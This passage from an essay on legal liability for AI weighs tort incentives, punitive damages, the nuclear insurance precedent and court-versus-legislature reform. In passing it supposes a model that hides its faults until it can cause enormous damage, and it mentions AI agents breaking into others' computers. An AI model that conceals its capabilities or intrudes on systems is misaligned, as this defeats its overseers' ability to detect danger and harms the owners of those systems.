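The company therefore bears a twentieth of the risk it creates. If a safeguard costing $2 billion would halve the chance of disaster, it would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 billion. It would reduce the company's expected damages by only $0.25 billion, so the threat of being sued would not persuade the company to buy it. Even a careful company that estimated the odds correctly would make this decision.

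The result depends on the company's size relative to the harm. A $50 billion company is small by the standards of this suit. EconoTimes reported in November that Anthropic was seeking to raise up to $64 billion by selling new shares, and Google's owner, Alphabet, is worth more than $1 trillion. Alphabet could in principle pay the whole bill in this example, but it could not pay for a $20 trillion disaster, and its shares would be worth far less after one.

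Insurance could correct the incentive if insurers charged more for riskier models. But a company worth $50 billion has no financial reason to insure against a $1 trillion claim, because most of the policy would protect other people. Enough cover may not exist anyway. The nonprofits cite Anthropic's share-offering documents, which they say warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

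### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks tort law can be adapted to this problem. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes charging companies for catastrophic risk while they can still pay. When a model causes a smaller accident that reveals a danger of something much worse, the court would add punitive damages based on the larger risk the company took.

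In the same example, the company's expected payment falls $9.5 billion short of the risk it creates. Suppose the model also has a 50 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident through the same weakness. To close the gap, a court would have to award $19 billion in punitive damages for that accident, because half of $19 billion is $9.5 billion. The company would then have reason to buy the $2 billion safeguard. The break-in at Hugging Face could be such a case, since the losses were probably tiny compared with those a more capable group of agents could cause.

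Weil would also make developers strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, as courts already do for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, which remain hazardous even when everyone takes care. Under strict liability, a victim would not have to identify the careless step in a training process that the developer only partly understands. Finally, he would have legislators require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities.

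The punitive damages in the example may be unconstitutional because they are 190 times the compensation. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. An award of nine times the compensation would be $0.9 billion, which would add only $0.45 billion to the company's expected payment. The court upheld a much higher ratio in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more than it did. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it.

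Courts would also have to change their own rules. American judges generally allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, and Weil would award them without any of these. The earlier range for such a reversal is 15 to 35 years. Strict liability for AI development could come sooner, because a court would only be extending the rule about blasting. Insurance would only partly complement punitive damages, since California does not allow insurers to cover them.

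The proposal also depends on the smaller accident happening first. A model that hides its faults until it can do enormous damage would never cause one, and a company that expected a $19 billion award might work hard to conceal a $100 million accident. Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not occur, relying on experts who disagree wildly. A rough estimate may still be better than the present system, in which the company pays nothing for most of the catastrophic risk. The need for a smaller accident is a more serious weakness, because the proposal has no effect on risks that give no warning.

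### The nuclear bargain

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would provide at most $60 million of coverage per reactor, and companies refused to build reactors that could bankrupt them. In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause up to $7 billion in property damage.

The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, required reactor operators to buy all the private insurance they could get. The government promised another $500 million, and the act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. That was 8 percent of the property damage in the government's own worst-case estimate. For losses above the cap, victims would have to ask Congress for help.

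Later amendments improved the arrangement for victims. From 1966, operators could be required to waive most of their legal defences after a major accident, so claimants would not have to prove negligence. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's money with a shared fund. If damages from an accident exceed the reactor's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The total available is now about $16 billion. Sharing the losses gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the industry set up its own body to inspect members. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident, well within the insurance limits.

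The scheme's shared fund would probably transfer best to AI, since there are few leading developers and they can judge one another's work. The cap would transfer badly, because a $16 billion cap would cut the expected payment of the $50 billion company in the example from $0.5 billion to $0.16 billion. Nuclear engineers could also estimate the worst accident at a particular site, whereas nobody has a credible upper limit for AI.

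Price-Anderson did not entirely displace the ordinary courts. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that federal safety regulation did not prevent a jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages after plutonium contaminated a laboratory worker at a nuclear fuel plant. But to keep reactors safe, Congress required operators of commercial reactors to get a federal licence rather than relying on lawsuits. American AI developers need no licence to train or release a model.

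## Whether courts or legislatures should lead

Because Congress has created no licensing system for AI, American judges already govern it by default. In *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Cuéllar (2019), then a justice of the California Supreme Court, described judge-made law as a backstop through which society already regulated AI, "and rightly so". Other writers want legislators to take over, and some think American tort law already does more harm than good. Much of the disagreement is about whether courts' or legislatures' mistakes last longer, and the history of privity, privacy and native title offers some evidence.

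### Old rules for new machines

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that legislators should do less. In his account, people respond to a new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and the legislation is usually a mistake because general rules already cover the harm.

He uses defamation as an example. ChatGPT once stated falsely that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. A libel with no human author does not need a new law, because courts have never cared who composed the words. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company was liable for misprinting a car repair shop's slogan in its directory as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". By the same reasoning, a developer is liable if its careless design produces a libel, or if it learns of one and keeps publishing it.

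Courts also have an old doctrine for accidents that nobody can fully explain, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). It lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens only when somebody has been careless. In the classic case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a window onto a passer-by. In 2013 a federal judge in California let drivers sue Toyota over sudden acceleration, although their expert could not identify the precise software bug. Plaintiffs suing AI developers face the same difficulty and could use that ruling.

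Dickinson's argument is strongest where courts only have to extend a rule. He admits that some cases are harder, such as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. Judges could leave the victim without compensation, infer carelessness or make the manufacturer strictly liable. Existing law offers some support for each option, so general rules do not settle who pays. American courts took 19 years after Traynor's opinion in the Coca-Cola case to adopt strict liability, and people injured in the meantime still had to prove carelessness.

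### What lawsuits bring to light

Catherine Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a more moderate case for courts. She thinks judges have repeatedly adapted product liability to new dangers, from cars to mass production, and can do it again. The record only partly supports her, since Mississippi had cars for half a century before its judges dropped the privity requirement.

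Sharkey's argument about information is better. A drug company tests a new medicine before sale, but some risks appear only when a larger and more varied population takes it. Regulators cannot watch all of the roughly 11,000 drugs on the American market. The threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to keep looking for dangers and report them, which gives regulators information they can use. Sharkey thinks liability could do the same for AI until legislators know enough to write sensible safety rules, and she ultimately wants both liability and safety rules.

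She would also have judges ask whether a company mass-produces the software and whether it can harm many people, instead of whether it is tangible. ChatGPT would then be a product, because everyone starts with the same system, while a model trained on one law firm's files might be a service. Under the third Restatement, courts are already supposed to consider the purposes of strict liability when the definition of a product is unclear. A court that followed this advice could treat ChatGPT as a product by extending existing doctrine, with little of the overruling that would otherwise be likely.

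Matthew Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), agrees that litigation is good at uncovering what happened in one accident, but argues that it is worse at showing whether a technology is dangerous overall, because the evidence concerns only the feature that hurt the plaintiff. If an AI financial adviser loses a great deal on one investment but leaves most clients richer, only the losing investment is likely to reach court.

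Lawyers also choose cases they can win, which are not necessarily the cases that would prevent the most harm. The chatbot suits fit that prediction fairly well, since a teenager's death gives a jury an identifiable victim and a grieving family, while a break-in by an AI agent does not.

### Whose mistakes last longer

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), Dickinson and Frazier compare technology-specific statutes to wet cement poured during an earthquake. Businesses adapt to a statute, some come to depend on it, and it stays in force after the technology has changed. Their example is AI bills that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Legislators meant to cover only the largest models, but ordinary models soon pass the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

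Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to stop hackers and extended in 1996 to practically every computer connected to the internet. The act forbids exceeding "authorized access", and prosecutors and employers argued that this ban covered people who broke a workplace computer policy. In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading, six to three, in the case of a policeman who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons.

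Courts share the blame for that delay. Congress wrote a vague statute, but judges took 25 years after the 1996 amendment to settle what it meant. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about the phrase for years, and any one of them could have read it narrowly from the start.

The following cases give little reason to think that judges correct their mistakes faster than legislators do. Mississippi's 1928 ruling for Ford stood for 38 years, New York's rule on obvious dangers for 26, and Blackburn's ruling on native title for 21. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, is now 30 years old.

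Courts have a clearer advantage in limiting how far a mistake reaches. When Mississippi kept the privity rule, it did not hurt anyone suing in New York, while a bad act of Congress applies nationwide. But this advantage is smaller for AI, because a company that offers one model nationwide may design it for the strictest state. Dickinson and Frazier make this point about state legislation. A California rule on flammable furniture led manufacturers to use potentially toxic flame retardants throughout the country. A large California verdict against a chatbot company could likewise affect chatbot design nationwide.

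### Slow, inexpert and hard to predict

Scherer's main complaint is that judges don't begin to develop the rules for a technology until it has done harm. A state's highest court can often decline to hear an appeal, which leaves the rules unclear for longer. Scherer thought in 2016 that tort law would be adequate if AI kept improving gradually but was unsuited to an industry that changed quickly, and the AI industry has since changed very quickly.

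Dickinson and Frazier reply that moving slowly can be better than locking in a mistake. That is reasonable for a question such as how much a chatbot should remember about its users, since later cases can correct an early error, but it is a poor answer to a cyberattack on a hospital or a weapon that a model helped to build. Even they would allow narrow, temporary legislation for new dangers that affect the whole system.

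Regulators can be slow too. Before issuing a rule, a federal agency has to analyse its effects, get approval from the White House's regulatory office and take public comments. It then often has to defend the rule in court. Scherer concedes that a rule may arrive after the product it covers is obsolete.

His complaint about expertise has a similar weakness. Judges know little about machine learning, and each side hires experts who support its case. But legislators are generalists too, and usually only one committee hears the experts testify. Agencies can hire specialists, but AI companies pay more, especially when a technology is new and few people understand it.

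People also need to know the rules in advance. OpenAI could not have known in May 2024 whether strict liability would apply to GPT-4o, and no court had decided the question by December 2026. If a court eventually rules that it does, the rule will probably apply to conversations that took place years earlier. Europe's directive, by contrast, gave companies two years' notice.

Cardozo defended such rulings by arguing that a careful company already knows its duty, but that defence does not apply under strict liability, where a careful company can still be held liable.

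Statutes do not always give clear notice either. From 1995, Montana had no fixed daytime speed limit for cars and required drivers to be "reasonable and prudent". The state's highest court struck down that standard in 1998 as too vague. Europe's new test requires a product to be as safe as people are entitled to expect, which leaves a chatbot developer about as uncertain as an American judge's standard would. Legislators give better notice than courts only if they write specific rules, and specific rules become outdated fastest.

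### Tort law as a bad regulator

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has a different objection. He argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that expansive tort law is itself a form of regulation, and a bad one. Judges and professors created it in the mid-twentieth century, largely without a vote, and juries then began to second-guess specialists.

Ball's example is the weedkiller Roundup. In 2014 a hose broke and soaked Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper in California, with weedkiller, and a few months later he learned that he had cancer. A jury awarded him $289 million, which appeals reduced to about $21 million. Some 154,000 similar claims followed and cost the manufacturer more than $10 billion, although the Environmental Protection Agency considers the chemical unlikely to cause cancer. Ball overstates the scientific agreement. The World Health Organization's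 cancer research agency classified the chemical as a probable carcinogen in 2015, so some expert opinion supported the jury's verdict.

Ball also blames liability for the insurance trouble of the 1970s and 1980s. Doctors' premiums rose by 30 percent a year for a time, towns lost their insurance and removed diving boards, and vaccine makers left the market. Tort law was probably one of several causes. Economists also point to falling interest rates, which left insurers with less investment income to make up for policies they had sold too cheaply.

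Ball concludes that this system works like a casino, in which a few plaintiffs win huge sums and most injured people get nothing. He is right that voters did not choose strict liability, but legislatures could have reversed it, just as some reversed court decisions abolishing charitable immunity. Many states later capped damages but kept the rest of the system.

In his second essay on Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes that AI companies and their business customers divide the risk by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. Participating developers would be protected from tort suits. The main difficulty, raised in a reader's comment below the essay, is that a bystander hurt by an AI system never signed a contract. If the bystander cannot sue a careless developer, the loss falls on the person who could do least to prevent it. Ball suggests that contracts could provide for third parties,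 but neither company would have much reason to protect strangers well. He accepts that his scheme would not cover catastrophes.

### Before any verdict

Courts might influence companies long before they settle the law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in early 2025 that the legal system might be the biggest limit on the use of powerful AI, because no society would accept "AI did that" as an excuse. Company lawyers who agree will ask for changes before any verdict.

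Companies have made such changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about five weeks after the Raines sued. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations with its characters that November, six months after Conway let Garcia's suit proceed. But over the same period the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, California passed SB 243, and newspapers reported the deaths at length. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, partly by creating the publicity, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other pressures.

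Research on other industries has linked liability to both more and less innovation. In 1993 the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that inventors patented fewer new medical implants after lawsuits over failed jaw implants made plastics suppliers more afraid of liability.

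In a 2010 review, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell concluded that product liability had added little to the safety of several widely sold products, because customers and regulators already demanded that they be safe. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that the evidence was too limited for such a broad conclusion. If Polinsky and Shavell are right, liability should matter most for harm to outsiders in areas without regulation. A developer may lose customers if its chatbot endangers users but lose none if its agent breaks into a stranger's computer, which is one reason to take the agent cases seriously. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks the present rules are too weak to rein in such agents.

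Insurers could reward careful companies with lower premiums, but part of their early response to AI has been to avoid covering it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries connected with generative AI. A company without cover has more to lose, but no insurer checks its precautions.

The threat of lawsuits can make companies learn less about their own products. An engineer who investigates an incident properly has to write down what went wrong, and a plaintiff's lawyer can later demand the document. Michael Celone and colleagues argue, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), that AI companies therefore document too few incidents, which also leaves their boards poorly informed. This is the opposite of the effect Sharkey expects. Both effects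 are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the law protects companies that investigate honestly.

### A statute for the duty, courts for the detail

Several proposals would divide the work between legislatures and courts. In the simplest, legislators decide who owes a duty to whom, and judges and juries decide what that duty requires. Congress did this in its 1908 law for interstate railways, which made railways liable when one employee carelessly injured another but left juries to decide what counted as careless. A similar AI statute could classify software as a product, as the AI LEAD Act would, and leave judges to decide which designs are defective.

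Legislation would avoid the 15 to 35 years that courts take to reverse a doctrine, and an act of Congress would also avoid the wait for each state to follow. Legislation would not shorten disputes over what a statute means, as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows.

Scherer proposes an agency that would test AI systems and certify the safe ones. Certification would be voluntary, but developers of uncertified systems would be strictly liable, while victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence. Companies could test uncertified systems in a closed environment without strict liability, and the agency might forbid tests on networked computers.

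Scherer's plan would also spare courts much of the argument about which standard applies. Its weak point is that AI companies release new versions often. Scherer suggests a faster review for these, modelled on the one for generic drugs. But a generic drug is a copy of an approved medicine, while a new model may behave quite differently from the last one.

### Keeping statutes up to date

In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), Guido Calabresi, then a Yale law professor and later a federal judge, proposed that courts be able to revise outdated statutes as they revise old precedents, or threaten to do so unless the legislature acted. Legislatures pass laws more easily than they repeal them, so many statutes remain in force after they have lost their support and no longer fit the law around them. Calabresi thought judges already revised such statutes by straining their wording, and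 that they should be open about it.

His proposal would shorten the time a bad statute survives, but it would not speed up the first response to a new technology. Critics object that it would let unelected judges discard laws passed by elected legislators, a power American courts have never openly claimed. Courts that needed fifty years to drop privity also seem unlikely to notice quickly that a statute is out of date.

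Dickinson and Frazier want legislators to write laws that include ways to correct them. They propose *sunset clauses*, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and *sunrise clauses*, which delay a law until some condition holds, such as an agency having the staff to enforce it. They would also require a formal review of what the law has achieved. They doubt that American politicians will do any of this, because voters reward visible action more than patience.

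Congress has put an expiry date on a liability statute at least once, for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act had a ten-year term, which forced Congress to revisit it, and the 1975 renewal added the reactor owners' shared fund. But in 2024 Congress extended the act for 40 years, so it won't be forced to review it again for decades. An AI statute with a five-year term would keep up better with the technology, though companies might be tempted to wait for it to lapse.

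### Asking a higher court sooner

Some of the delay in court comes from procedure, and judges could reduce it without new law. A federal trial judge can allow a party to appeal a disputed question of law before final judgment if the answer would decide much of the case, though Conway declined to do so in *Garcia*. In California, Schulman could mark the question of whether ChatGPT is a product as suitable for early review, although the appeal court could still decline to hear it.

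Federal courts can also ask a state's highest court what the state's law is. In 2020, in a case about a toddler who had swallowed a remote control's battery, a federal appeals court asked the Texas Supreme Court whether Amazon counted as the seller of the remote, which another company had sold on its site. The Texas court answered no about six months later. California and Florida accept such questions from federal appeals courts but not from trial judges, so neither Seeborg nor Conway could have asked directly.

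These procedures could save years when courts extend a doctrine. They would not help reverse one if the state's judges still prefer the old rule. A quick answer may also come before anyone knows the facts well. The Texas ruling binds the state's courts in later suits against Amazon.

### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, which published Prosser's section 402A, announced a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024 (*ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). The project's leader, Mark Geistfeld of New York University, said there was too little case law to restate. The institute is therefore writing Principles, which mainly advise legislatures, agencies and companies but can also guide courts in a new field. They will cover bodily injury and property damage. Other projects will cover defamation and privacy.

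The participants listed for the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* include lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and lawyers who represent injured people. Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, is on the list, as are Carolyn Kuhl and Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the state and federal judges in charge of the social media cases. The two judges disagreed in 2023 about whether platforms or their features were products.

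The project could help a rule spread faster between states and give the first judges to adopt it a text to copy, but it is unlikely to help in the earliest cases. Participants met to discuss a draft in June 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* expects courts to face the main questions long before the final volume appears. The project also seems unlikely to expand liability as section 402A did, given the views of the two scholars writing it. According to *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, on the institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, Geistfeld warns that expanding liability would make it much more expensive to compensate victims through insurance. His co-author, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for developers of large models.

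Britain has tried a quicker version. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a draft statement on AI and English law without waiting for a test case, and took comments until 13 February 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. The draft considers, among other things, whether anyone is liable for a chatbot's false statements. Like a Restatement, it does not bind judges.

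### Paying without a lawsuit

Legislators could also take some injuries out of the courts, as they did with workers' compensation. In 2019 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed this for highly automated vehicles. Manufacturers would pay for injuries arising from the operation of their vehicles, whether or not the vehicle had a defect, and victims would give up the right to sue them in tort. The scheme would begin only when a quarter of all registered vehicles were highly automated, which is a kind of sunrise clause.

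Unlike the other designs, a no-fault scheme shortens the years that each victim spends proving a case. It depends on an event that is easy to recognise, such as a car crash or a fall at work. Vaccine injuries are harder to recognise, so when Congress set up a no-fault fund in 1986 to keep vaccine manufacturers in the market, it had to draw up a table of injuries that the fund would presume a vaccine had caused if they appeared within a set time. Families whose children's illnesses were not in the table still had to prove the cause, often after long disputes between experts.

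A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would raise the same difficulty, since suicides usually have many causes, which are often disputed. A fund for computer break-ins by AI agents looks more workable, because the break-in would be the qualifying event and a few large developers could pay into the fund even when nobody could tell whose model was responsible.
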